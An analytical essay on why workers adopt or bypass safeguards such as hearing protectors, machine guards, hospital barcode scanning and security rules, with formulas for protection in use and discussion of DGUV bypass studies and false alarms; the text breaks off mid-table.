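# Why operators adopt or bypass safety measures: protection against fit with the work

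## Protection on paper and protection in use

A safeguard is any equipment, rule or check meant to prevent or reduce harm. Examples include machine guards, earplugs, hospital alarms, body armour, the locks on nuclear weapons, and prompts for a person to approve an AI system's next action. Many safeguards work only if the operator, meaning the person or unit that does the work, goes along with them. But operators often take a device off, switch it off or click past it, or choose a weaker one that interferes less with the job. The organisations that buy and enforce safeguards face a similar choice between the protection with the best rating and the protection people will tolerate.

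Earplugs can block plenty of noise when worn and still give construction workers little protection over a shift, because the workers often go without them. Between 1998 and 2004, University of Washington researchers gave construction workers around Puget Sound small meters that logged noise minute by minute, while the workers noted on a card when they wore hearing protection. *Noise Exposure and Hearing Protection Use Among Construction Workers in Washington State* (Seixas and Neitzel, 2004) also reports tests on 44 workers, in which earplugs cut the sound by an average of 19.5 decibels (dB). The scale is logarithmic, so a cut of 20 dB lets through one hundredth of the sound energy. That is plenty for these sites, where noise averaged about 87 dBA (decibels adjusted to the sensitivity of human hearing) over a full shift and the recommended limit is 85. But the workers wore protection for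 only 17% of the minutes above 85 dBA. The researchers estimated that hearing protection lowered exposure over a whole shift by an average of 2.7 dB and brought fewer than one in five of the overexposed shifts under the limit.

### The terms

Rated protection is how much harm a safeguard prevents when someone uses it exactly as designed. For these earplugs, the rating on the label was about 29 dB. Protection in use is how much harm the safeguard prevents given how often and how well people use it, which here was 2.7 dB. Some of the loss came from imperfect fit, since the plugs gave 19.5 dB in real ears, but most of it came from the time people spent not wearing them.

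Compliance cost is the time, effort, discomfort or lost performance that using a safeguard imposes on the operator. *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998), the noise guidance from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), lists the reasons workers most often give for not wearing hearing protectors: discomfort, trouble hearing speech and warning signals, and a belief that they will go deaf whatever they do. The first two are compliance costs, and they can increase with the protector's rating. The South Australian regulator SafeWork SA notes that heavy-duty earmuffs weigh more and clamp the head harder. Workers may well be most inclined to take off the protectors with the highest ratings.

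Bypassing a safeguard means disabling, removing, skipping or automatically approving it when it is supposed to be active. A workaround is an unofficial way of getting the work done that avoids all or part of a safeguard. A worker who pulls out an earplug to hear the foreman has bypassed it. Inserting the earplug loosely so that speech still gets through is a workaround, and from a distance it looks like proper use. ISHN's *Calculating your noise reduction needs*, a safety trade article, describes both habits among people who wear high-rated protectors in only moderate noise.

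Over a shift or a year, four outcomes are possible. In full use, the safeguard works as designed for the whole exposure. In partial use, it works for only some of the exposure. The operator or employer may instead adopt a weaker safeguard and use it. In bypass, the strong safeguard stays in the rulebook but is routinely out of use. An inspector who checks only whether the site has issued 30 dB earplugs cannot tell full use, partial use and bypass apart. Only the weaker safeguard looks like a concession on paper, even where it protects more than the partial use it replaced.

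### Work as imagined and work as done

Ergonomists distinguish work-as-imagined from work-as-done. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams define the first as how we think people should do a job to get the intended result, and the second as the direct experience of the people who do it, whose first priority is to meet the goals they are responsible for. In a noisy workplace, work-as-imagined has everyone putting in earplugs before entering the noise. But inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK regulator, found employees who were already in the noise and had to walk a long way to fetch their plugs, according to HSE Review's *UK HSE stresses active management of hearing protection*.

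Hollnagel and Clay-Williams use the two terms without claiming that either version of the work is right. An article on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary warns that people who assume the plan is correct will see every difference from it as a deviation by the worker. They will then have little reason to ask whether anyone could have followed the plan.

Clinical work goes right far more often than it goes wrong, and in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) attribute this to staff who keep adjusting what they do to the conditions they meet. They argue that conventional safety management in health care overlooks this. It treats people as a hazard because they are the most variable part of the system, and it responds by enforcing compliance and removing variation. If Hollnagel and his colleagues are right, a safeguard that forbids all adjustment may remove some of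 what was keeping people safe.

The argument has a limit, which earplugs illustrate. The adjustments that Hollnagel and colleagues have in mind keep the job going right in ways that people on the spot can see. Without earplugs, the worker hears the instruction and the wall goes up. But noise-induced hearing loss is permanent and builds up over years, so nobody on the site can trace it to a particular day. An adjustment can therefore help the work and still harm the person who makes it, and having good reasons to depart from a plan is not evidence that the departure is safe.

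Computer security had a related idea by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* included "psychological acceptability" among its design principles. Under this principle, a protection mechanism should be easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly, and it should match their existing idea of what they want to protect. By that standard, a lock that is hard to pick is still a bad lock if everyone props the door open. The tutorial's glossary also defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access to an object. The rule gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed, so it works only if the person makes that judgment.

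Designers who follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle should care about routine use, but the principle doesn't specify how much protection to give up for it, so they need some arithmetic to decide.

### The rule for protection in use

Suppose that an operator with no safeguard would suffer a certain amount of harm, spread evenly over the exposure. The safeguard covers a share *s* of the exposure, and wherever it is in place it prevents a fraction *e* of the harm. The uncovered part then contributes 1 − *s* of the original harm and the covered part contributes *s* × (1 − *e*). Together they make 1 − *e* × *s*, so the fraction of harm prevented is *e* × *s*:

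protection in use = effectiveness × share of exposure covered

A safeguard that is 95% effective but used for 40% of the exposure prevents 38% of the harm, while one that is 70% effective and used for 90% of the exposure prevents 63%. The stronger safeguard would prevent more harm than the weaker one only if operators used it for more than 66% of the exposure (0.63 ÷ 0.95).

The same calculation can help decide where to direct effort. At 40% use, perfecting the stronger safeguard would raise protection only from 38% to 40%, while getting people to use the existing version half the time would raise it to 47.5%.

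The effectiveness in the rule has to be what people achieve in practice, and a label is a poor guide to that. NIOSH explains that manufacturers' ratings for hearing protectors come from laboratories, where experimenters fit the devices on trained listeners. In two of its own field studies, from the late 1970s and early 1980s, in-ear protectors gave less than half the noise reduction measured in the laboratory. Someone who multiplies a laboratory rating by an optimistic guess about use therefore overestimates both effectiveness and use.

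### Hearing protectors and respirators

Percentages make partial use look fairly harmless, since a safeguard in use 95% of the time appears to lose only a twentieth of its value. For noise the loss is much larger. Neitzel and Seixas (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Hearing Protection Among Construction Workers*, calculated each worker's exposure by adding up the sound energy of every minute in the shift, after lowering the level in those minutes when the worker had protection in. If the noise is constant, their sum reduces to a short formula. Let *A* be the protector's rated attenuation in decibels (the amount by which it cuts the sound) and *f* the fraction of the time that the worker wears it. During the fraction 1 − *f* all the energy reaches the ear, and during the fraction *f* only 10^(−*A*/10) of it does. Dividing the unprotected energy by this total, and turning the ratio back into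 decibels, gives

effective attenuation = 10·log10( 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*·10^(−*A*/10)) )

A 30 dB hearing protector lets through one thousandth of the sound energy. If a worker wears it for 95% of a shift, the fraction of energy that reaches the ear is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or 0.05095, which gives an effective attenuation of 12.9 dB. The unprotected 5% of the shift delivers more than fifty times as much energy as the protected 95%. If the worker wears the same protector for half the shift, the effective attenuation is 3 dB.

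The formula also implies that effective attenuation cannot exceed 10·log10(1/(1 − *f*)), however good the protector. This limit is 3 dB for a protector worn half the time, 10 dB for 90% and 13 dB for 95%. Near the limit, a better protector adds almost nothing, and only more wearing time helps. A 15 dB protector worn all day therefore protects better than a 30 dB one left out for more than about 15 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

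| Outcome | Example, in steady noise over eight hours | Protection in use |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | 30 dB protector, in all shift | 30 dB |
| Partial use | 30 dB protector, out for 24 minutes | 12.9 dB |
| Weaker safeguard | 15 dB protector, in all shift | 15 dB |
| Bypass | 30 dB protector, in a pocket all shift | 0 dB |

Official guidance gives figures that agree with the formula. According to HSE's *Removal of hearing protectors severely reduces protection*, a 25 dB protector gives only 14 dB if the wearer takes it off for two minutes in an hour, and no protector can give more than 3 dB if worn half the time. *Hearing Protectors*, from the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety (CCOHS), reproduces HSE's figures for other gaps: the 25 dB protector gives 17 dB if removed for one minute in an hour, 11 dB for five minutes and 8 dB for ten. NIOSH's figure is slightly higher than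 the formula's. For a 30 dB protector removed for 30 minutes in an eight-hour day, NIOSH gives 15 dB and the formula gives 12 dB, so at least half the rated protection is lost.

The earlier rule can also be expressed as the percentage of sound energy blocked. A 30 dB protector blocks 99.9% of sound energy while worn, so it blocks 94.9% if worn 95% of the time. The 15 dB protector, worn throughout, blocks 96.8%. The first therefore lets in 5.1% of the energy and the second 3.2%, so the ear receives about 60% more with the first. For very effective safeguards, it is better to compare the harm that remains than the harm prevented, because figures such as 94.9% and 96.8% look nearly equal.

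Respirators follow the same formula without the logarithm. A respirator's protection factor is the concentration of a contaminant outside the mask divided by the concentration inside. With a protection factor *P* and a fraction *f* of the time worn, the effective factor is 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*P*). A mask with a factor of 1,000, worn 99% of the time, has an effective factor of about 91. It is off for less than five minutes of an eight-hour shift, yet it protects less than a mask with a factor of 100 worn for the whole shift. This calculation applies when contamination is steady and the harm depends on the total dose. It leaves out leaks and poor fit, which would also affect protection in the field.

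### Finding out how long people wear them

Wearing time limits how much protection a worker gets, so an employer needs to know it, but asking people once a year is a bad way to find out. In Neitzel and Seixas's questionnaires, 48% of the answers were that the worker "always" wore protection in high noise. The researchers could compare the questionnaire with the minute-by-minute record for 115 workers. The 50 who had said "always" wore protection for about a third of the time they spent in noise above 85 dBA, and those who had said "sometimes" wore it for about a tenth. The ironworkers and insulation workers who had said "always" never wore it above 85 dBA on the recorded shifts. The record was not fully objective either, because workers filled in their own cards, but they did so on the same day, at breaks and at the end of the shift.

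The same caution applies to survey figures from elsewhere. In *Hearing Protection Among Workers Exposed to Occupational Noise*, a study of the South African aluminium industry, 51% of participants reported always using protectors, close to the share in Washington. *The influencing factors of hearing protection device usage among noise-exposed workers*, a survey of 524 workers in Guangdong, found that 69% wore theirs at least 90% of the time. Even if that figure is accurate, a worker who wears protectors 90% of the time gets at most 10 dB of protection in steady noise.

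NIOSH concludes, "The best hearing protector is the one that the worker will wear." CCOHS gives much the same advice and tells employers to offer several types. HSE reminds employees of their duty to make full use of the protectors they receive, but it also asks employers to provide quiet areas, or protectors with built-in communication, so that nobody has to take them off to talk. These measures make compliance easier without changing the protector's rating.

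The formula gives the wearing time at which a weaker protector would protect better, but justifying a switch to weaker protectors also requires evidence that people would wear them that long. In the Washington study, use ranged from 4% of loud minutes among insulation workers to 59% among operating engineers, who run heavy equipment, but the study did not compare strong protectors with weak ones. NIOSH ranks removing noise from the workplace above any protector. A quieter machine protects everyone near it for the whole shift without needing their cooperation.

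### When the arithmetic holds

Both the rule and the formula assume constant exposure. Where the danger varies, protection depends on the share of the danger covered, which can be very different from the share of the time covered. In a shift with 470 minutes at 85 dBA and ten minutes at 100 dBA, the ten loud minutes carry about 40% of the day's sound energy. A worker who takes out a 30 dB protector for just those ten minutes gets about 4 dB of protection, while the constant-noise formula gives nearly 17 dB. A worker who wears it only for those ten minutes gets about 2 dB, while the formula gives 0.1 dB.

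They also assume that people's reasons for leaving a safeguard off are unrelated to how dangerous the moment is. This was roughly true on the Washington sites, where workers wore hearing protection for 16% of all monitored minutes, 17.1% of those above 85 dBA and 17.5% of those above 90 dBA. Other safeguards may get in the way most when the danger is greatest, and operators who stop using them at those moments have much less protection than their average use would suggest.

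Averages across people can also mislead. Putting the Washington averages into the formula, with 20 dB earplugs worn 17% of the time, gives 0.8 dB of protection, but the researchers estimated 2.7 dB. For operating engineers, the formula gives just under 4 dB, against an estimate of 10.9 dB. Uneven noise may explain part of the gap, but the main reason is probably that use was close to all or nothing. The engineers' use averaged 59% and varied from shift to shift by almost as much as is arithmetically possible for that average, which happens only if they wore protection for nearly the whole of some shifts and hardly at all in others. Six shifts in ten at 20 dB and four at zero average 12 dB, close to the researchers' figure.

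So the formula applies to one person's exposure, not to a crew's average. A site manager who knows only that the crew wears protection 59% of the time cannot tell whether everyone gets 4 dB or most are well protected and the rest have nothing. If everyone gets 4 dB, the manager needs a protector that people can keep in all day. If most are well protected, the protector already suits them, and the manager has to find out why the others leave it out.

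## What makes people bypass a safeguard

Operators spend time and effort on a safeguard every time they use it, but they rarely see it prevent anything. A machinist who has to stop the machine before opening a guard door loses a minute or two at every jam. If the door one day prevents an injury, the machinist notices only the lost time.

Suppose bypassing the door carries a one in 1,000 chance of serious injury each year. An operator who does it for ten years has a 99% chance of avoiding serious injury, and saves time on every shift. A company with 500 such operators can expect a serious injury about every two years. The operator therefore concludes from experience that the bypass is harmless while the company's safety officer concludes that it is dangerous, even though both have read their evidence correctly.

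### How often people bypass machine guards

Much of the evidence on machine guards comes from Germany, where the statutory accident insurers also inspect workplaces. Their accident statistics did not record whether anyone had bypassed a guard, so in 2003 they began a study of metalworking companies. Their umbrella body, now called DGUV, published the study in 2006.

For the study, 940 people filled in a short questionnaire in 2004, many of them at training courses. About 65% were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were other course participants from the shop floor or management. Separately, inspectors on routine visits completed a longer form, with the operator if possible, whenever they found a bypassed safeguard or staff pointed one out. These forms yielded 202 cases.

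In the survey reported in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), 940 respondents estimated on average that 37% of protective devices were bypassed at least some of the time, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. Between 2020 and 2022, DGUV's research institute surveyed another 839 people, mostly safety professionals, and published the results in *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*.

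| | 2006 study | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Metalworking | All sectors |
| What respondents estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Permanently bypassed | 14% | 10% |
| Temporarily bypassed | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

The lower total in the later survey is weak evidence of progress, because that survey counted machines rather than devices and covered different industries. Its respondents estimated that 39.6% of machines in woodworking and metalworking alone were affected, but even this is hard to compare with the earlier 37% of devices. A machine with several devices counts as affected if one of them is bypassed, so the share of machines will usually be higher than the share of devices. However, 57.3% of the later respondents believed that bypassing had declined over the previous decade.

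All these figures are estimates, and nobody counted a random sample of machines. DGUV considered a full count in 2003 but rejected it because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 companies. In 2006, company safety specialists put the figure at just under a third of devices, lower than the respondents as a whole did. The later survey recruited people through trade fairs, trade journals and social media advertising, which may have attracted those who had already met the problem. Answers to that survey varied widely.

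The estimates support the view that bypassing is common. Different groups of people who know the machines put the rate, on average, at between a fifth and two fifths. In a Swiss survey, the accident insurer Suva also found bypassed protective devices in half of 300 companies, according to Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah (2020), in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*.

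The estimates don't show how much protection is lost, which depends on how long a "temporary" bypass lasts and how much of the danger occurs during it. A guard that is open only while someone clears a jam may be missing for most of the danger, like an earplug taken out for the loudest minutes. The respondents in 2006 also attributed about a quarter of accidents to bypassing, but this too is an opinion, and the accident statistics could not confirm it.

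### Which guards, and for which tasks

In the later survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when they open. The figure was 32.1% for fixed guards, such as fences and covers, and 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches through a beam. DGUV explains that operators generally find these devices less of a hindrance. Light barriers are also harder to disable by simple means, so the survey can't show how much of the difference comes from convenience. Light barriers cannot replace every door, because they don't block pieces of metal that fly out of the machine.

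Disabling a guard door is easy. The usual switch has a separate metal key, the actuator, which is fixed to the door and slides into the switch when the door closes. An operator can unscrew the actuator and leave it in the switch, and the machine will run with the door open. In the 2006 cases, about three quarters of bypasses required no special tool or key, and the average bypass took 12 minutes. Switch manufacturers told the researchers privately that they sold far more actuators than switches.

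Respondents to the later survey said people most often bypassed safeguards to find and clear faults (63.3%), to set up and adjust the machine (52.1%) and to repair it (51.1%). All three tasks require watching moving parts closely or moving them precisely, and a closed door gets in the way.

These tasks take up a small part of the working day, but the bypass often outlasts them. In 69% of the 2006 cases, operators who had disabled a guard for a particular task left it disabled for automatic production, although they could nearly always have restored it quickly. A guard that is a nuisance for ten minutes a week can therefore be disabled all week. This also endangers people who don't know about the bypass, and 5% of the operators in the 2006 cases did not know that a guard on their machine had been bypassed.

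### How operators see the danger

In DGUV's 202 cases, operators rated the danger from the bypass much lower than inspectors and safety specialists did. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), the operators' average rating was 2.53 and the experts' was 4.23. More than half of the experts rated the danger high or very high, compared with only 9% of the operators. Nearly 90% of operators knew about the bypass on their machine, but only 7% felt unsafe.

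DGUV's psychologists explained this by reinforcement. After each uneventful shift, the time saved rewards the operator for bypassing, and the operator's estimate of the danger falls. Eventually the operator goes from thinking "nothing has happened so far" to "nothing ever happens". This is related to habituation, but the operator loses a sense of danger rather than attention to a signal. Only 3% of operators saw bypassing as a sporting challenge. DGUV suggested showing operators their risk over a whole working life. In the example above, a yearly risk of one in 1,000 grows to about 4% over 40 years.

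DGUV assumed that the experts' rating was close to the truth and concluded that the operators underestimated the hazard. The study did not measure the hazard independently. Inspectors could overestimate it, because they learn about the machines on which someone got hurt. But 27 accidents and 13 near misses had occurred on the 202 machines. Although DGUV could not attribute all of them to bypassing, they are hard to reconcile with most operators' view that the danger was low or very low.

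More than a fifth of the operators had received no instruction, so better training should help if operators misjudge the danger. But training would not prevent them from losing time at every jam.

### What superiors tolerate

Operators also have to consider how their superiors will react. In DGUV's later survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a bypass. Where superiors tolerated bypassing, at least in some circumstances, respondents estimated that safeguards were bypassed on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% where superiors did not tolerate it. For permanent bypasses, the estimates were 10.9% and 5.7%.

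DGUV sees this as a sign of how strongly managers influence behaviour. That is plausible, but some of the difference probably comes from how the survey measured tolerance. The survey asked whether a superior had known of a bypass and treated that knowledge as tolerance, but a superior can know of a bypass only where one exists. Companies with badly designed machines would have more bypasses and therefore more superiors who knew of one.

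In the 2006 cases, some 60% of those questioned said that the company tolerated bypassing, and 14% said it expected operators to do it. Among operators, 83% saw an advantage for the company in bypassing. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to do it. Under such conditions, operators have to explain the production they lose by keeping the guard closed, but they don't have to explain opening it unless there is an accident.

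DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) describes a death at a glass-grinding machine from which someone had removed the light barrier. The court gave the company's management a prison sentence and a fine for tolerating the removal. Such a penalty is severe but, like the accident itself, rare, so it may weigh little against a daily production target.

### When the machine cannot run safely

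Some operators bypass a guard because it is slow or annoying, and others because they could not do the job with it in place. DGUV's engineers tried to separate these cases by asking whether the machine had a safe way to carry out the necessary manual work, such as a mode that lets the operator open the door while the machine moves slowly.

Of the 202 machines, 100 had a guard bypassed in automatic mode, and 60 of those had no safe solution for the manual work that automatic production required. In special modes such as set-up, 82 machines had a bypass and 63 had no safe solution. The study's overview puts the proportion without a safe solution at only 30 to 40%, possibly because it divides by all 202 machines. On either count, design faults that operators could not correct led to much of the bypassing.

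KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), an article from the German commission that represents worker protection in setting technical standards, notes that such machines break European law, which requires manufacturers to prepare a machine for every necessary operating mode. Yet about half of the bypassed machines in the 2006 study carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets the law.

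Where a safe solution did exist, operators complained mainly about visibility and speed. The guard restricted the view in five of eight cases on machining centres, which cut and drill parts automatically, and slowed the work in seven of twelve cases on computer-controlled lathes and milling machines. The engineers had some doubts about the visibility complaint, since coolant and flying chips hide the workpiece on a machining centre even with the door open, so an operator's stated reason may be only part of the real one.

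The two kinds of bypass need different remedies. Punishment, training and tamper-proof screws may deter someone who only wants to save a minute. If the machine cannot run without a bypass, DGUV expects these measures only to change how people bypass the safeguard, because the parts still have to be made. In that case, the remedy is a new operating mode or a different machine.

Stricter protection may have increased bypassing. DGUV found more bypassing on machines built from 1995 onwards, when the European machinery rules became binding. It suspected that manufacturers who were unsure how to comply had enclosed their machines, and that operators then opened the enclosures. The sample contained only bypassed machines, so it cannot show that newer machines were bypassed at a higher rate, but the suspicion fits what operators said about the guards.

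Providing an official mode with fewer safeguards does not reliably prevent bypassing either. Some manufacturers had added a "process observation" mode, in which the machine runs with very few safeguards so that the operator can watch it cut. According to DGUV, operators often used this mode for work it was not meant for, so DGUV recommended it only where no other solution would work.

### Scoring the incentive to bypass

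DGUV's institute turned these findings into a method for judging how much a guard tempts people to bypass it, if possible before anyone buys the machine. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) describes it as a matrix with one row for each task in the machine's life, from installation to repair. Someone who knows how to operate the machine fills it in separately for each safeguard:

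1. For each task, the assessor notes the operating mode in which people do it. If the manufacturer does not permit the task in that mode, the incentive is "high" and the assessment of the task ends there.
2. If the mode is permitted, the assessor asks whether the task is possible without a bypass. If it is not, the incentive is again "high".
3. If it is possible, the assessor imagines that the safeguard is gone and rates each advantage this would bring as 0 (none), + (slight) or ++ (clear).
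4. A single + or ++ makes the incentive "present". If every entry is 0, it is "low".
5. The safeguard as a whole receives the rating of its worst task.

On one lathe in the 2006 study, for example, operators finished turned parts by holding emery cloth against them as they spun. The spindle turned too slowly for this in set-up mode, so operators did it in automatic mode with the guard bypassed. The first two rows of the table apply the matrix to this situation, and the last two apply it to hypothetical improvements to the machine.

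| How the operator smooths the part | Assessor's finding | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| In automatic mode, with the door open | Mode not permitted for this task | High |
| In set-up mode, with the spindle too slow | Task impossible without a bypass | High |
| In a faster set-up mode, holding down a button throughout | Possible, but a bypass would be easier (+) | Present |
| In a mode as quick and easy as the bypass | No advantage | Low |

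The fifth step forbids averaging across tasks because a bypass made for one task may stay in place for others. Suppose the lathe has 20 tasks and the door hinders only the one that uses emery cloth. An average would make the door look harmless, but an operator who disables it for that task may leave it disabled for the other 19.

*Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices* (Tomei, 2012) lists 11 possible advantages of bypassing a safeguard, including speed, precision, visibility, less physical effort and fewer interruptions. Tomei, a safety engineer, suggests scoring each advantage and also looking at the total for the task, since several small advantages may together be reason enough to bypass the safeguard. In DGUV's matrix, one slight advantage has the same effect as ten clear ones, so the matrix is cautious but poor at ranking the guards that most need attention.

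A "high" rating means the machine is unsafe and needs to change. A "present" rating is less conclusive. DGUV states that an assessor cannot tell from the matrix alone whether anyone will act on the incentive, because that also depends on how much the hindrance bothers each person and on what the company tolerates. The matrix also doesn't measure how dangerous the bypass would be, so the assessor needs a separate risk assessment to decide what to fix first.

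The method has since become part of ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocked guards, and DGUV's web application *MaSeM* automates it. Evidence that its ratings predict behaviour is hard to find. Haghighi and colleagues had five safety practitioners in Quebec try a related tool on 18 machines and 37 activities. The practitioners rated their overall satisfaction with it at 82%, which shows that people can use such a tool. But they had chosen machines whose safeguards they already knew were being bypassed, so the trial could not show whether the tool distinguishes these from machines whose safeguards people don't bypass.

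### The compliance budget

The matrix covers one safeguard and one task at a time, but people usually have to comply with many safeguards at once. In *The Compliance Budget* (2008), the computer security researchers Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham argued that employees are willing to put only a limited amount of effort into their employer's security. Every password change, encrypted drive and blocked website uses up some of that effort. Employees comply until they reach their limit, then start to skip safeguards.

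Suppose an employee will put up with ten minutes of security work a day and already has eight. A new check that takes four minutes exceeds that limit, although it might have been acceptable in another company. The employee may then drop the new check or an older one, and will probably choose the one that is easiest to skip rather than the one that protects least. A security manager who wants to add a check should therefore look for an old one to remove. This also implies that a useless safeguard does harm, because it uses up effort that a useful one needs.

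Beautement and colleagues developed the idea of a compliance budget from interviews with 17 employees of two companies, who described weighing the drawbacks and benefits to themselves and to the organisation. The interviews are enough to suggest how people think about compliance, but not to measure anyone's budget. Unless someone can estimate the budget in advance, the theory could be used to explain any lapse afterwards by saying that the employee's budget had run out. A more useful prediction is that compliance with one rule should fall when an employer adds an unrelated one, which an employer could test.

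### Is it rational to ignore security advice?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users were right to reject much security advice, because the effort of following it would outweigh the harm the attacks caused them. Security experts had often described users as lazy or ignorant for choosing weak passwords and ignoring warnings.

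Everyone who follows security advice spends time on it every day, but only the few who would have become victims benefit. Herley's example is an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to put right. That averages six minutes per user a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow uses more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

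Herley applied the same reasoning to phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. Experts advised people to check web addresses carefully. If about 180 million American internet users each spent one minute a day on this, and their time was worth twice the minimum wage, the checking would cost nearly $16 billion a year, about a hundred times the total losses from phishing.

This is the most favourable case for the operator's reasoning, because the harm and the effort of preventing it can be measured in the same units. A phishing victim loses hours or money, and so does everyone who follows the advice. Injuries can't be compared with working time so directly. If a guard adds ten minutes of work to each shift, or about 37 hours a year, and prevents a yearly injury risk of one in 1,000, a company loses about 37,000 working hours for each injury it avoids. Whether that is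 too much depends on what a hand is worth, which the calculation can't determine.

The argument also leaves out harm to other people. A nurse who skips a check saves time, but the patient bears the risk. Herley's title refers to a similar problem, that the experts who write security advice do not lose the time that users spend following it. A full account has to include the burdens on everyone, and the result can differ from what is rational for the person who decides.

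The losses Herley uses also come from a world in which many people take some care. If everyone stopped, attackers would find more victims and losses would grow, so present losses do not necessarily set an upper limit on what precautions are worth. The argument also does not show that individual users can tell good advice from worthless advice. The German machine operators, too, weighed the danger in their own way and probably got it wrong.

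### Barcodes in hospitals

Hospitals introduced barcode scanning to catch medication errors at the bedside, the last point where anyone can stop them. The nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine, and a computer compares both with the doctor's order. If the patient, drug, dose or time doesn't match, the system issues a warning.

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Ross Koppel and colleagues studied how nurses used these systems in practice. They observed nurses, interviewed staff at five hospitals, attended meetings and analysed records of warnings that nurses had overridden. They found 15 types of workaround, in three groups. Nurses skipped steps, such as scanning the patient; performed steps in the wrong order, such as recording a drug as given before giving it; or added steps the designers had not intended, such as fixing copies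 of patients' barcodes to carts, door frames or their own belts.

*Usable Security vs. Workflow Realities* (Blythe, Kothari and colleagues) cites a similar case from another hospital study, in which clinicians copied the wristband barcodes onto a clipboard and scanned them there when the bracelet was hard to reach. Scanning the clipboard confirms that the drug matches the barcode, but not that the right patient is in the bed. The scan looks the same in the computer as a wrist scan, so the hospital's records show a patient check that did not take place.

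Koppel and colleagues identified 31 types of cause, and divided them among the technology, the task, the organisation, the patient and the surroundings. Many made proper scanning impossible. Patients had chewed or soaked their wristbands, labels were torn or smudged, some drugs had no barcode, batteries failed and the wireless connection dropped out. In an emergency there was no time to scan. The distinction from the German workshops applies here too, because a nurse with an unreadable wristband and a patient who needs medicine now is in the same position as the operator of a machine with no set-up mode.

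The nurses overrode warnings for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the medicines they recorded. Those figures probably understate the problem, since a nurse who scans a copied barcode triggers no warning. But some overrides must have been correct, for instance where the computer's record was out of date. The study described errors that the workarounds could cause, such as wrong drugs and wrong doses, but did not measure how many patients were harmed.

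### When staff build their own safeguards

Hospital staff also bypass computer security. Blythe and colleagues describe a hospital that fitted each of its mobile computers with a proximity sensor to log clinicians out when they walked away. Clinicians constantly step away to fetch something or talk to a patient, and they lost time and unsaved data when the computers logged them out, so they put foam cups over the sensors. Elsewhere, teams had their most junior member press the space bar from time to time to prevent logouts.

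In another of their cases, a government establishment's strict approval process for network accounts took so long that most summer interns would have left before receiving one. The interns needed a network for some of their tasks, so they used unencrypted wi-fi from nearby coffee shops. Blythe and colleagues suggest that guest access to a controlled network would have reduced the risk. They argue more generally that a policy designed around the work, even if it is weaker than the one originally intended, will probably protect better than a strict one that people evade. They base this judgement on case studies and did not measure the security of either kind of policy.

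Strict rules can also work without resistance. Blythe and colleagues note that the New York Stock Exchange logs out all its users shortly after 5 p.m. In many offices people would object because they would still be finishing the day's tasks. Trading at the exchange has ended by then, so the rule barely disrupts users' work.

People who cannot follow a rule may still try to achieve its purpose. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), Iacovos Kirlappos, Simon Parkin and Angela Sasse examined 118 interviews with employees of a multinational company. They found many who fell outside researchers' usual division of employees into those who complied and those who did not. These employees thought the official rule was unworkable but still cared about security, so they devised their own, less demanding protection. The paper calls this shadow security because security staff and senior managers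 usually could not see it.

Staff who bypass a safeguard sometimes still keep some control over who has access, which is a kind of shadow security. A team may share one password for a device but tell it only to people on the ward. A clinician in an isolation room may ask a trusted colleague outside to enter an order under the clinician's name, because going to the computer would mean taking off gloves, mask and gown. In both cases, the computer's record no longer shows who did what.

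Kirlappos and colleagues advised organisations to learn from these arrangements before trying to eliminate them. An improvised safeguard is evidence of how much protection people will accept without enforcement, and it shows which part of the official rule they could not fit into their work. It may still be inadequate, because employees design it around the risks they know about. The clinicians who share a password, for example, may never hear of a breach that sharing it made possible. People who know more about the risks cannot correct the arrangement because it is hidden from them.

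## False alarms and safeguards designed to interrupt less

An alarm takes up its user's time whenever it goes off, even when nothing is wrong. A more sensitive alarm usually detects more dangers but also gives more false alarms. If people start to ignore it or switch it off, it may prevent less harm than a less sensitive alarm that misses some dangers.

### When danger is rare, most alarms are false

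Suppose one event in 1,000 is dangerous and a buyer can choose between two detectors. The sensitive detector catches 99% of dangerous events but gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. The quiet detector catches 80% of dangerous events and gives a false alarm for 0.1% of harmless ones.

Out of 100,000 events, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are harmless. The sensitive detector gives 99 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms are correct. The quiet detector gives 80 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 44% are correct.

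More generally, let *p* be the share of events that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous events that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless events that set it off. Then

share of alarms that are correct = *p*·*d* / (*p*·*d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

When *p* is small, the share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on the false-alarm rate *f*. Raising the quiet detector's detection rate from 80% to 99% would increase its share only from 44% to 50%. Cutting the sensitive detector's false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would increase its share from 2% to 50%.

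A detector's rated protection is its detection rate, but its protection in use also depends on what share of its alarms people heed. For example, people might heed 10% of the alarms from a sensitive detector, because nearly all are false, and 90% of the alarms from one that sounds less often.

| | Sensitive detector | Quiet detector |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous events detected | 99% | 80% |
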